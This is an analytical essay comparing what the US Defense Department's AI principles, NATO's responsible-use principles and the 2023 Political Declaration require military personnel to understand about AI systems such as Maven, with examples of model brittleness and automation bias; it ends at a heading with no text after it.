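# What the US, NATO and Political Declaration texts on military AI require people to understand

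## The three texts and the problem they address

Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that armed forces use learn from examples, so no programmer writes the rules they follow, and nobody can read those rules in the finished system. A model that finds tanks in satellite pictures is a very large set of numbers, none of which describes what a tank looks like. A person still has to decide whether to use the model, and that person and the chain of command are accountable for the result.

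Three texts address this problem by making human understanding a condition of using military AI. They are the US Department of Defense's AI Ethical Principles (2020), NATO's Principles of Responsible Use (2021), and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which the United States developed and other states endorsed. None of them is a treaty or statute, and all three cover much more than weapons.

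### Models that learn

Machine learning starts with examples, perhaps thousands of images, each with a label such as "tank" or "no tank". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first its answers are close to random. A training program compares each answer with the label, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It goes through all the examples many times. After training, the formula turns an image's pixels into a score, say 0.93 for "tank". The developers then test it on images they held back from training.

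A good result on images held back from training shows that the model works on pictures like the ones it learned from, but not which features it uses to recognize a tank. It could be using the outline of the turret, or the sand if most of the tanks in the collection were photographed in a desert.

Performance can drop when conditions change, sometimes sharply. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Its developers had trained it to look for a single missile from an oblique angle, and the testers then asked it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. The program's own estimate of its success rate was 90 per cent, but the true rate was nearer 25 per cent, according to the headline of *This Air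 Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The overestimate matters more than the low success rate, because an operator (a person who runs a system or acts directly on its output) who relied on it would expect nine correct identifications in ten and get two or three. The test shows that a model's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls sharply, but the figures come from an official's remarks about an experimental program with very narrow training data, so they are no guide to how fielded systems perform.

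Engineers call such a model brittle. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, explained in a 2020 report that brittleness comes from training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. Developers of driverless cars can collect the missing images. Fudzilla reports that this is harder for militaries because they may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little of anything else.

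Maven, a system that US forces use in operations, has shown the same sensitivity. The Pentagon project, which began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent, Nordot reported, drawing on Bloomberg's work. These figures date from 2024, and the system may have improved since. Even so, an operator who is told only the overall accuracy, and not how much snow lowers it, will trust the system far too much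 in snow.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), quoting Bloomberg, describes how an AI program scanned satellite images one summer evening in 2020 at Fort Liberty in North Carolina and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps looked at the selection and decided it was right, and the system then sent a message to a mobile rocket launcher. Their check was useful because soldiers can recognise a tank without help. Luke Cropsey, an official who oversaw the Air Force's "battle network" programmes, said more generally in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that with narrow uses, people still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess the system. By the same reasoning, the check weakens once people can no longer relate a task's inputs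 to its outputs.

By 2026 US forces were making many such decisions. A Pentagon memo that year made Maven a program of record and pushed every branch of the US military to adopt it by September, Air Force Times reported. US forces used Maven in the war with Iran, where they struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths on over-reliance on AI. One strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points instead to outdated target databases as the cause of that strike. If that account is right, the people who approved the strike needed to know how old the records were, and a better understanding of the recognition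 model would not have told them.

### Explainability, traceability and automation bias

Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell a person why a system gave a particular output. Saying that the score was 0.93 doesn't explain why the system gave that score. A map of the pixels that raised the score most is a partial explanation, because it would show if the model was reacting to sand. Explanations for large learned models are usually partial in this way.

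Traceability is the ability to follow, from records, how people built, tested, changed and used a system. A system can be traceable without being explainable. Even if nobody could say why the missile program marked a given object, a record of its training images would show that they were all taken from one angle. Seeing that record would give a commander (a person who authorises or directs a system's use without necessarily operating it) good reason not to use the program on overhead imagery.

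Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) describe people who over-trust a machine and reflexively follow its recommendations. At Fort Liberty, a soldier with this bias would have glanced at the marked object and confirmed it because the program had marked it. The log would have recorded that a human approved the target, even though the human check had added nothing. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, connects the bias with ignorance of the system. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), he argues that service members need to understand what AI systems cannot do and recognise when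 they should not hand a decision to a machine.

### The US principles, February 2020

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper approved five AI principles in a memorandum released on 24 February 2020, as Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good, not evil* (2020) reported. The principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Secretary, had recommended principles the previous October after consulting experts and the public for 15 months.

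The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* covers understanding under the principle "traceable", which requires the department to develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions. The department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* reports that its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, described them at the press briefing as a foundation for the design, development, deployment and use of AI.

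The principles are internal policy with modest legal force, and they build on law that already binds the department: the Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (the statutes on the armed forces) and the law of war. A second memorandum, from the Deputy Secretary in May 2021, reaffirmed them and added six tenets for implementing them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, telling reporters that the 2021 document is "a memo" and "not a department instruction". She added that the department had signalled that people should implement it. The department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, by contrast, is a formal directive.

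A day after the department released the principles, The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized how little detail there was on applying them to the battlefield. The department now keeps its 2020 announcement in a historical web collection, with a warning that some of the information may be out of date. In October 2026, however, GAO still described the department's "Responsible AI" approach as implementing the principles.

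President Trump's executive order of 5 September 2025 authorises "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, but the old name remains the controlling one in statutes until Congress changes the law (*Restoring the United States Department of War*, Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included the new name in its version of the annual defence bill (*Senate committee backs Department of War name change*, Military Times, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Freking, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill that same month in protest over the war with Iran (*The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, War on the Rocks). In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text (*The 2026 Midterms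 And The National Security Outlook*, Legal 500, 2026).

### The NATO principles, October 2021

NATO's defence ministers agreed to the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). The strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted, but the alliance published a summary that sets out six Principles of Responsible Use. The third, "Explainability and Traceability", begins "AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent".

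Both the member states and the alliance's own bodies make this commitment for applications they develop or consider for deployment. It covers every type of AI application, and NATO expects to use AI at the "enterprise" and mission-support levels as well as in operations. The principles do not change existing national and international obligations. They serve as a baseline for members, some of which, including the United States, already had their own national principles. A member that ignored them would break a political promise to its allies.

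### The Political Declaration, 2023

The United States presented a draft of the third text on 16 February 2023, at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, dates the revised, final version to 9 November 2023 in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The US State Department counted 47 endorsing states within about a week of that date, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023).

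Paragraph G of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". This understanding is meant to help them judge each use in its context and make them less prone to automation bias.

The Declaration is as broad in scope as the other two texts. Its phrase "military AI capabilities" covers software that advises commanders or fuses intelligence, as well as systems for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Steene and Jenks insist that the phrase is not a euphemism for weapons. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the text, so their commentary is good evidence of what the drafters meant. It is weaker evidence of what other states believe they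 endorsed, and Steene and Jenks say openly that they want to promote the Declaration.

States that endorse the Declaration commit, as a matter of policy, to implement its measures and to release appropriate information about how they are doing so. The Declaration does not create or change any obligations under international law.

### What a person would have to know

The three texts cover a wide range of AI uses, which makes it harder to determine what they require people to understand. The Department of Defense reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal by itself). One clause on understanding has to cover all these uses, whether the person involved is a payroll clerk or an artillery officer.

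Understanding even a single system can mean knowing several different things. A soldier who has to confirm a tank on a screen may know the system's status (what it is doing at that moment), its performance (how often it is right, and how much worse it gets in snow), its reasons (why it marked this particular object) or its mechanism (how the formula turns pixels into a score). An engineer could know the mechanism thoroughly without knowing how snow affects performance, and a soldier with two winters of experience could know the reverse. The commander who authorised the system may never see the screen. What would each of them have to know to meet the requirement?

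## Who must understand, and what

The three texts set different requirements. The US principle concerns how the Department of Defense develops and deploys AI. NATO's principle concerns the product and does not specify who must understand it. The Declaration concerns the training of particular people.

The table has two rows for the Declaration because its drafters dealt with people and records in separate paragraphs.

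| Clause | Who | What | Standard | Purpose | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principle "traceable" (2020) | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, development processes and operational methods | "Appropriate" understanding | None stated | Transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedure and documentation |
| NATO principle "Explainability and Traceability" (2021) | Nobody named | The AI application | "Appropriately" understandable and transparent | None stated in the clause | Review methodologies, sources and procedures; verification, assessment and validation |
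| Declaration, paragraph G (2023) | Personnel who use a system or approve its use | Its capabilities and limitations | "Sufficiently" understand | Appropriate judgments in context; less automation bias | Training |
| Declaration, paragraph F (2023) | A state's "relevant defense personnel" | Methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation | Transparent and auditable | None stated | The way developers build the system |

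*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes NATO's principles as substantially similar to the US ones. That is fair overall, but much less so for the clauses on understanding. For example, a soldier might use a tank-recognition system in snow without knowing that its accuracy drops there, as Maven's did in tests. Under the Declaration, this is a failure, because training should have taught the soldier, as a user, about that limitation. NATO's principle allows this if the developers documented the drop clearly and reviewers could check it, because the principle requires an application to be understandable, which it can be even if nobody has understood it.

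It is unclear how the US principle applies here. The soldier may or may not be "relevant", and accuracy in snow isn't obviously part of the technology or the development processes. It fits best under "operational methods", which the principle doesn't define.

"Understandable" also depends on the reader, since an engineer can follow equations that would be useless to an infantry company. NATO's clause lists reviews, verification, assessment and validation as the means. The people who certify a system do this work, so the drafters probably had them in mind. Two other NATO principles, which call for "clear human responsibility" and "appropriate human-machine interaction", concern people more directly, but neither requires those people to understand the system. The alliance's stated aim for all six principles is coherence among its members, so that their forces can work together. That aim may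 explain the focus on the product, because one ally can inspect another's software more easily than it can examine another's soldiers.

### From "technical experts" to "relevant personnel"

The US clause was originally about what technical experts should understand. The Defense Innovation Board voted unanimously for five principles on 31 October 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). Under the third principle, as worded in the board's supporting document, *AI Principles*, the department's "AI engineering discipline should be sufficiently advanced" for "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of its AI systems.

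Four months later the Department of Defense adopted a different sentence, whose subject is the department's AI capabilities instead of its engineering discipline. "Should" became "will", and the requirement now applies when the department deploys a system as well as when it develops one. The department also replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated work on the principles. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reported that he pointed to this phrase as a place where the department had gone further than the Board, because it covers more people.

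The list of what those people must understand hardly changed. The technology, the development processes and the operational methods all come from the Board's version, which listed them as things a technical expert should know. The department widened the group but kept a list written for experts, which is largely why the clause is hard to apply to a commander.

The Department of Defense also added the word "with" to the Board's wording. In the 2020 principle, relevant personnel should have an understanding "including with" transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and documentation, so the records are a means to understanding. The Board wrote only "including", which makes the records look like part of what the experts should understand. The Department of Defense (2021) dropped "with" in the memorandum that reaffirmed the principles, probably by accident, since the memorandum otherwise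 repeats the 2020 principle almost word for word. The difference could matter to a commander, because under the 2021 wording relevant personnel should also understand the data sources and documentation, whereas under the 2020 wording the department could keep good records for engineers to consult.

### What the Board meant by traceability

The Defense Innovation Board explained traceability mostly as keeping and using records. During development, the appropriate people in the department should receive the design methodology, the design documents and the data sources. The Board pointed to "datasheets for datasets", forms on which the makers of a dataset write down their assumptions, how and when they collected the examples, how they cleaned and labelled them, and which uses they had in mind.

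After deployment, the department could automatically test a system on hypothetical cases to look for bias, brittleness or a shift away from its training conditions, building up a history of its performance. It could also review a system after each deployment, but this requires stored data, and small devices at the front have little room or power for storage. Finally, the department could log who used a system and for what purpose. The Board was concerned here about "off-label" use, meaning use for a task the system was not designed for.

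The Board's explanation of "traceable" doesn't cover explaining individual outputs. The Board discussed explainable AI under its "reliable" principle, as one possible way to verify a model, and thought that the level of explainability should depend on whether lives were at stake. Some later readers interpret "traceable" more broadly. Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), a set of teaching slides from a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, includes the rationale for decisions and recommendations under that heading, though the slides carry a notice that they are not official policy.

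The Board limited its clause to technical experts, but in its chapter on the department's existing ethics framework it wrote that commanders, operators and legal advisers also need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. According to the Department of Defense, Board members said at the time of the vote that the new principles addressed only questions the existing framework might not cover. Together, these statements suggest that the Board saw engineers' understanding as a new problem and commanders' understanding as a duty that the existing framework already covered.

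### The two versions of the Declaration

In February 2023, the State Department published twelve guidelines, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced. The November version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten lettered paragraphs and a separate list of commitments.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | Military organisations adopt and implement "these principles" (A) |
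| Law | Legal reviews and similar steps to keep use lawful | The same, and states consider using AI to protect civilians better (B) |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | Removed |
| Senior officials | Oversee all high-consequence capabilities | Oversee them "effectively and appropriately" (C) |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" to minimise it (D) |
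| Care | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care (E) |
| Records | Auditable | Transparent to, and auditable by, relevant defence personnel (F) |
| Training | People understand a system and can make judgments in context | People understand it in order to make such judgments and reduce automation bias (G) |
| Uses | Explicit and well defined | No change of substance (H) |
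| Testing | Throughout the life cycle, with monitoring of systems that keep learning | Monitoring becomes one example of how to check such systems (I) |
| Safeguards | Systems can detect unintended consequences, and people can switch them off | These abilities become examples of safeguards (J) |
| Further talks | A guideline, which mentions exports | A commitment, with no mention of exports |

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also changed how it introduces its guidelines. The February text called them "best practices". The November text calls them "measures", which states should implement "at relevant stages" of a system's life instead of throughout it.

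The February training clause listed understanding a system and making judgments about its use as two separate results of training. The November version joined them with "in order to", so people are to understand a system so that they can judge its use. It also added automation bias, which makes the clause harder to satisfy, because a soldier may know how accurate a system is in snow and still confirm every tank it marks. Steene and Jenks write that people who understand a system will be less prone to this bias, but they offer no evidence for the claim.

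The Political Declaration had a separate clause on records from the start, similar to the second half of the US principle. The November version added a requirement about who must be able to read and audit them. Steene and Jenks paraphrase this as ensuring that relevant defence personnel "understand and can audit" the records, although paragraph F doesn't use the word "understand". They add that the paragraph gives no access to people outside a state's defence establishment, so a parliament or an ally couldn't rely on it to see the documentation.

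The American Journal of International Law note called the nuclear clause the February version's one significant innovation, but the November drafters removed it. They also removed "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the paragraph on care, a less conspicuous cut that matters more for what people must understand. Paragraph G, on training users and approvers, is now the only measure that mentions human judgment. Steene and Jenks don't discuss any of these changes, so the reasons for them remain a guess.

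### Engineer, tester, operator and commander

The engineers who build the system that marks tanks in satellite images are relevant personnel under the US principle on any reading. They need to know how the system works, which images it was trained on, who labelled them and what was missing. Many such engineers work for contractors, but the US principle could still cover them because it refers to "relevant personnel", whereas the "responsible" principle refers to "DoD personnel". Paragraph G of the Declaration doesn't cover an engineer who neither runs the system nor approves its use. Engineers contribute under the Declaration by producing records that satisfy paragraph F, and under NATO's principle by building a system that others can understand.

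The tester has to find out how the system performs, and can't choose good trials without knowing how the engineers built it. If all the training images show desert, the tester should try snow and forest. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that developers must state their assumptions about the operating environment, sensors, data and algorithm, to support testing as well as traceability. Paragraph F and NATO's "verification, assessment and validation" fit the tester best. Paragraph G leaves the tester out, although what operators and commanders learn about the system's limits starts with the tester's results.

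Knowing the mechanism is almost useless to the operator, who sees the marked object and has to confirm it. It helps more to know the system's status (whether the image is from today or last month) and how well it performs in the present conditions. The reasons for marking the object also help if they show what the system reacted to and the operator has time to look at them. Paragraph G clearly covers the operator. The US principle does so if "relevant personnel" includes users, and then mainly through the phrase "operational methods".

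The commander decides whether to use a system before anyone looks at a screen, and needs to know how it performs in the weather and terrain of the coming operation, whether the planned use has been tested, and whether the operators will have time to check what it marks. The commander doesn't need to follow the system's status from minute to minute. Steene and Jenks describe the people in paragraph G as "operators and/or commanders", but under the paragraph itself, both those who use a system and those who approve its use must have training.

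Legal advisers, whom the Board included, neither use a system nor approve its use when they advise on a strike, so the training requirement in paragraph G does not cover them. Steene and Jenks point out that paragraph C, on senior officials, covers development and deployment but not use. An official who approves the fielding of a system but never authorises a particular use of it may therefore have to oversee it under paragraph C without needing the training in paragraph G.

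### Can engineers understand on a commander's behalf?

Paragraph G rules out an arrangement in which the engineers understand a system and the commanders who order its use do not. The US principle can be read either way on this point.

There is a respectable case that the "traceable" principle doesn't require commanders to have this understanding. It can't mean that everybody must understand everything. The Declaration's paragraph on care uses the same phrase, "relevant personnel", and Steene and Jenks explain in discussing it that different groups develop, deploy and use a system. By analogy, engineers would be the relevant people for design, and a commander could rely on them as a ship's captain relies on the people who maintain the radar. The Board's list of things to understand supports this reading, because it was written for technical experts. So does the "responsible" principle, which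 already requires judgment and care from the department's personnel. A commander's ignorance might then breach "responsible" but not "traceable".

The 2020 edits count against the reading that only engineers must understand. If their understanding were enough, the Department of Defense would have had little reason to replace "technical experts", and Shanahan would have had little reason to present the new phrase as an advance. The department also added deployment, when operators and commanders take over. Its 2021 memorandum went to the commanders of the combatant commands, among others. Under the heading of warfighter trust, the department listed education and training, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback, none of which would be necessary if only engineers had to understand.

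Even the Defense Innovation Board, whose clause is the narrowest, argued that commanders and operators can't be held responsible without "certain epistemic thresholds", meaning a minimum of knowledge. It compared deciding to use an AI system to giving consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who sends the tank-recognition system into a snowstorm without knowing how it performs there makes a voluntary and intentional decision, but not an informed one. However, the Board made this argument under "responsible", so it shows more about what the Board expected of commanders than about what "traceable" requires.

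The principle seems to rule out commanders who know nothing about a system, since it is hard to argue that the person who authorises its use isn't relevant to it. It probably doesn't rule out commanders who couldn't describe the training procedure, because an appropriate understanding for a commander need not be an engineer's. It is less clear whether it rules out a commander who has had a general briefing on AI but doesn't know how the particular system fails. The principle doesn't mention limitations and gives no test of who is relevant, so the department could claim to have met it and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

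The Declaration closes most of this gap for the United States, at least as a political commitment. The State Department (2023) told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the United States had committed to fulfilling all the best practices in the February version. These already included training anyone who approves a system's use in its capabilities and limitations, so a general briefing on AI would not be enough for that commander.

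## How much understanding is enough

A commander needs to know more about an AI system than a general briefing on AI covers, but less than the system's engineers know. The US principle sets the level somewhere in between with the word "appropriate", NATO's with "appropriately" and the Declaration with "sufficiently". None of the texts defines its word, and people could reasonably read each word in at least three ways.

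On the minimal reading, people understand enough once they have completed the training their armed force requires. On the purpose reading, they must know whatever their decision requires, whether or not a course covered it. On the strong reading, they must be able to explain individual outputs, such as why the system marked one lorry and not the one behind it. The purpose reading fits the texts best, though it leaves a good deal unsettled.

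### What each kind of understanding is good for

The readings require different kinds of understanding, for example of a recogniser that monitors a road and raises an alert when it detects a military vehicle.

The recogniser's status can be hard to check because a failing model can produce alerts that look just like good ones. The Defense Innovation Board warned that machine-learned components may make it harder to estimate when a system is failing or working outside its intended use.

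Performance here means the share of military vehicles that the recogniser misses and the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags.

Reasons matter most when people have no independent way to check an output. The Board observed that AI can model countless options and recommend effective ones that look unorthodox to humans. Suppose such a system recommends a long detour for a supply convoy. If the planner knows that the system's routes usually work out, that is some grounds for accepting this one, but if the planner also learns that the system predicts flooding at a bridge, they can send somebody to look at the river.

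Knowing how the recogniser works may explain why it performs worse in snow, but measuring how much worse still requires a trial. A confused commander therefore does not always need more understanding.

### Three readings of "appropriate" and "sufficiently"

Under paragraph G of the Declaration, states should ensure that people "are trained so they sufficiently understand", which makes understanding the result that training has to produce. Steene and Jenks also treat understanding as the requirement, because users and commanders can't make the necessary judgments without it. The words "are trained" still give the minimal reading some support, and a government can count who finished a course but can't see directly what they understood.

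The US principle supports the minimal reading even less. It requires that personnel "possess" an understanding, and neither it nor NATO's clause mentions training. Armed forces will still be tempted by the minimal reading, because completed courses are the easiest thing to count.

The strong reading has its best support in NATO's text, where "Explainability" is half of the principle's title. But the clause under that title requires applications to be only "appropriately" understandable. The US drafting history also offers some support, since the Defense Innovation Board wrote that the ability to understand the logic behind recommendations is critical to trust, "at least in the near term". However, the Board tied the level of explainability to the stakes, so its statement doesn't support a duty to explain every output.

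The Declaration offers almost no support for the strong reading, under which people must be able to explain every output. Capabilities and limitations are general facts about a system, and a person can know them without being able to explain any single output. A US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote lists preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly among the Declaration's goals. Explanations of large learned models are usually partial, so a duty to explain every output would exclude many of the systems that the drafters evidently meant to allow.

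Paragraph G comes close to stating the purpose reading outright. It ties understanding to "appropriate context-informed judgments", so a person's understanding is sufficient if it supports those judgments. The US principle states no purpose, but the Board's commentary says personnel need an appropriate understanding of a system to build trust and to let people "remain involved and responsible".

The department's directive on autonomy in weapons also uses the word "appropriate", in a different phrase. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, the US delegation said that some people might find the word "overly vague", but argued that no single standard could suit every weapon. The appropriate level would vary with factors including the weapon's functions, how the operator interacts with it, the surroundings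 (such as how close civilians are), the risk and the mission's objective. The delegation added that engineers would keep inventing things, which was another reason for a flexible standard.

That statement was about judgment, not understanding, and it came four years before the department adopted its AI principles, so applying it to "appropriate understanding" is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because the Board quoted the statement at length in explaining its own principles and added that uses of AI across the department, from healthcare to logistics, would vary similarly.

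Steene and Jenks explain "appropriate" similarly elsewhere in the Declaration. They say that the more serious the consequences of a failure would be, the more rigorous the testing and the more stringent the safeguards should be. They don't apply this scale to the understanding in paragraph G, but it would be odd if a state had to test a weapon much more rigorously than a payroll program but didn't have to teach the weapon's users any more about it.

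A person's decision determines which facts they need, and the consequences of an error determine how sure of those facts they should be. A payroll clerk and an artillery officer may both have to know how often a program is wrong. The clerk can accept a rougher figure than the officer, because employees will complain and the office can correct their pay the following month.

Sometimes the purpose reading requires as much as the strong one. An operator may have to confirm a single vehicle at night from a thermal image too poor to judge by eye. The system's general success rate is a weak basis for that decision. The operator needs either to know why the system marked this vehicle or to have other evidence about it, such as a patrol report.

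### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the recogniser flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles that pass and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones. All figures in this example are invented. The commander uses the same recogniser on two roads, and 200 vehicles pass on each.

| | Northern road | Southern road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 20 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles | 180 | 195 |
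| Right alerts, on average | 18 | 4.5 |
| Wrong alerts, on average | 9 | 9.75 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 32% |

The recogniser performs identically on both roads, flagging 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. Two in three alerts are right on the northern road, but about two in three are wrong on the southern road, only because a smaller share of the vehicles there are military. If M military and C civilian vehicles pass, the share of right alerts is 0.9M ÷ (0.9M + 0.05C). Half of the alerts are right when 18 civilian vehicles pass for every military one, since 0.9 is 18 times 0.05. The northern road has 9 civilian vehicles for every military one, and the southern road has 39.

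A commander who knows only that the recogniser "finds 90 per cent of military vehicles" could easily think that 90 per cent of its alerts are right. That belief would be disastrous on the southern road if alerts led directly to strikes. Even a commander who knew that 67 per cent of alerts on the northern road are right would be badly wrong to assume the same of the southern road.

Knowing the network's internals would not correct the mistake, because an engineer who knew every parameter in the model still might not know how many farmers drive to market along the southern road. The commander needs the false alarm rate from the testers and a traffic estimate from patrols or earlier imagery. The traffic estimate isn't knowledge about AI. It fits the Declaration's phrase "context-informed judgments" well, but the US list of technology, development processes and operational methods rather badly.

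What a commander needs to know also depends on how the alerts will be used, so a single pass mark for "understanding the recogniser" would be inadequate. If an alert only sends a small drone to take a closer look, 32 per cent may be good enough, because a wrong alert only wastes a flight. The commander then mostly needs to know that the recogniser misses one military vehicle in ten. If soldiers will fire on an alert after a quick look at a screen, the commander also needs to know whether the soldiers can recognise a civilian lorry in the picture they see.

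### Failures that performance figures don't reveal

Performance figures describe how a system performed under the conditions in which it was tested. If dust on the southern road raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 15 per cent, only about 13 per cent of alerts would be right, and a commander who had only the old figures would not know. The experimental missile-recognition program that the US Air Force tested failed in this way.

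An average can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of vehicle. Suppose that ten of the 180 civilian vehicles on the northern road are tractors with trailers, and that tractors cause all nine false alarms. The false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent for all civilian vehicles, but it is 90 per cent for tractors. At harvest time, when the road is full of tractors, the recogniser would be nearly useless. A commander who knew the overall rates precisely might still not expect this.

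Knowing why the recogniser raised the wrong alerts would help here. If an engineer examined a few of them and found that the recogniser had reacted to the long shape of a towed load, the testers could try the recogniser on tractors before harvest. This is the best argument for taking the strong reading seriously, even though the texts don't support it as a general rule. It applies mostly to engineers and testers, since an operator with seconds to respond to an alert can seldom study an explanation.

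The Defense Innovation Board listed other failures that ordinary trials may not reveal. An opponent can design images to deceive a model. A system that keeps learning can change after its test. When several AI systems use one another's outputs, there may be too many possible situations to test their combined behaviour adequately. The Board also pointed out that some predictive systems may have no known right answer to check an output against. A commander may therefore have no trustworthy success rate to learn for a program that estimates where an enemy will move next month.

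The purpose reading still works in some of these cases. A commander who can't know how the recogniser performs in dust can still know that nobody has tested it in dust, and that is often enough to decide against relying on it. If developers wrote down their assumptions, as the Board wanted, that would help reveal such gaps. But a person can only learn about gaps that somebody has noticed. If the testers had never thought of counting the tractors separately, the recogniser's performance on them would surprise everyone.

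### The objection that the standard is too vague

Critics can fairly object that the purpose reading is circular. Paragraph G requires people to understand a system well enough to make appropriate judgments, and an appropriate judgment is presumably one made with enough understanding. Avoiding this circularity requires a standard for appropriate judgments that doesn't depend on understanding. In armed conflict, the law provides part of that standard. Steene and Jenks suggest that training under paragraph G could include the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilian from military objects whatever they know about AI. By that standard, a commander who orders strikes on every alert from the southern road has made a bad judgment. For payroll or recruitment, the standard has to come from elsewhere, such as employment rules, and the Declaration doesn't provide one.

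The objection that nobody can audit "sufficient" understanding is harder to answer. An inspector can check attendance lists, but these prove compliance only on the minimal reading. *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, a 2019 commentary by Morgan Dwyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raised a version of this problem before the department had adopted its principles. Dwyer asked whether the department should implement them as strict requirements or as more flexible features, which fast-moving software teams prefer. An inspector can check a strict requirement, but not "appropriate understanding" as it is now worded.

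An armed force could make the standard auditable internally by writing down, for each system and each use, the few facts the decision depends on, and then asking people about them. A commander about to use the recogniser on the southern road should be able to estimate what share of its alerts will be right. Anyone who answers "90 per cent" has failed, even if they are certified. Experiments on operators can show whether people who know such facts also act on them. But the armed force would write the questions and mark the answers itself, and the Declaration commits states to publish only "appropriate information" about implementation, so an outsider might never see the questions or the answers.

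The most serious objection is that operational pressure weakens the standard. Dwyer saw a possible "inherent tension" between the principles and speed. Congress had created ways to buy technology quickly by forgoing traditional oversight, and the Defense Innovation Board itself had encouraged the department to maximise speed in software development. US officials have tried to combine the two aims. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* records that Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, described the American approach in February 2023 as "responsible speed", but the phrase leaves open which aim takes priority when they conflict.

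Dwyer was writing about software development, but the difficulty is at least as great in combat. The Board wrote that an informed commander would have "the requisite information given the circumstances ruling at the time". This standard is sensible for judging someone who had to act on incomplete reports, but it also gives commanders an excuse. When an attack is expected within the hour, almost any amount of understanding could pass as all that the circumstances allowed.

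The purpose reading contains a partial reply. Urgency limits how much a commander can find out, but about two in three alerts on the southern road are wrong however little time there is. A commander who has no time to learn the false-alarm rate can still use the alerts for something less dangerous, such as directing a drone. The factors in the 2016 US explanation support this reply, because they include the risk and the presence of civilians but not lack of time. But the delegation didn't offer a complete list, and an official could easily count urgency as part of the "mission objective".

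Defenders can add that flexible standards are normal in military law. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No number defines "excessive", yet commanders and their lawyers apply the rule. The comparison is limited, though, because proportionality is binding law, and decades of manuals, legal advice and some court cases have given it content. "Appropriate understanding" has no such practice behind it, and no court applies it. The flexible wording would matter less if someone outside the armed forces could decide what it meant in a given case.

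### The Red Cross and the UN talks

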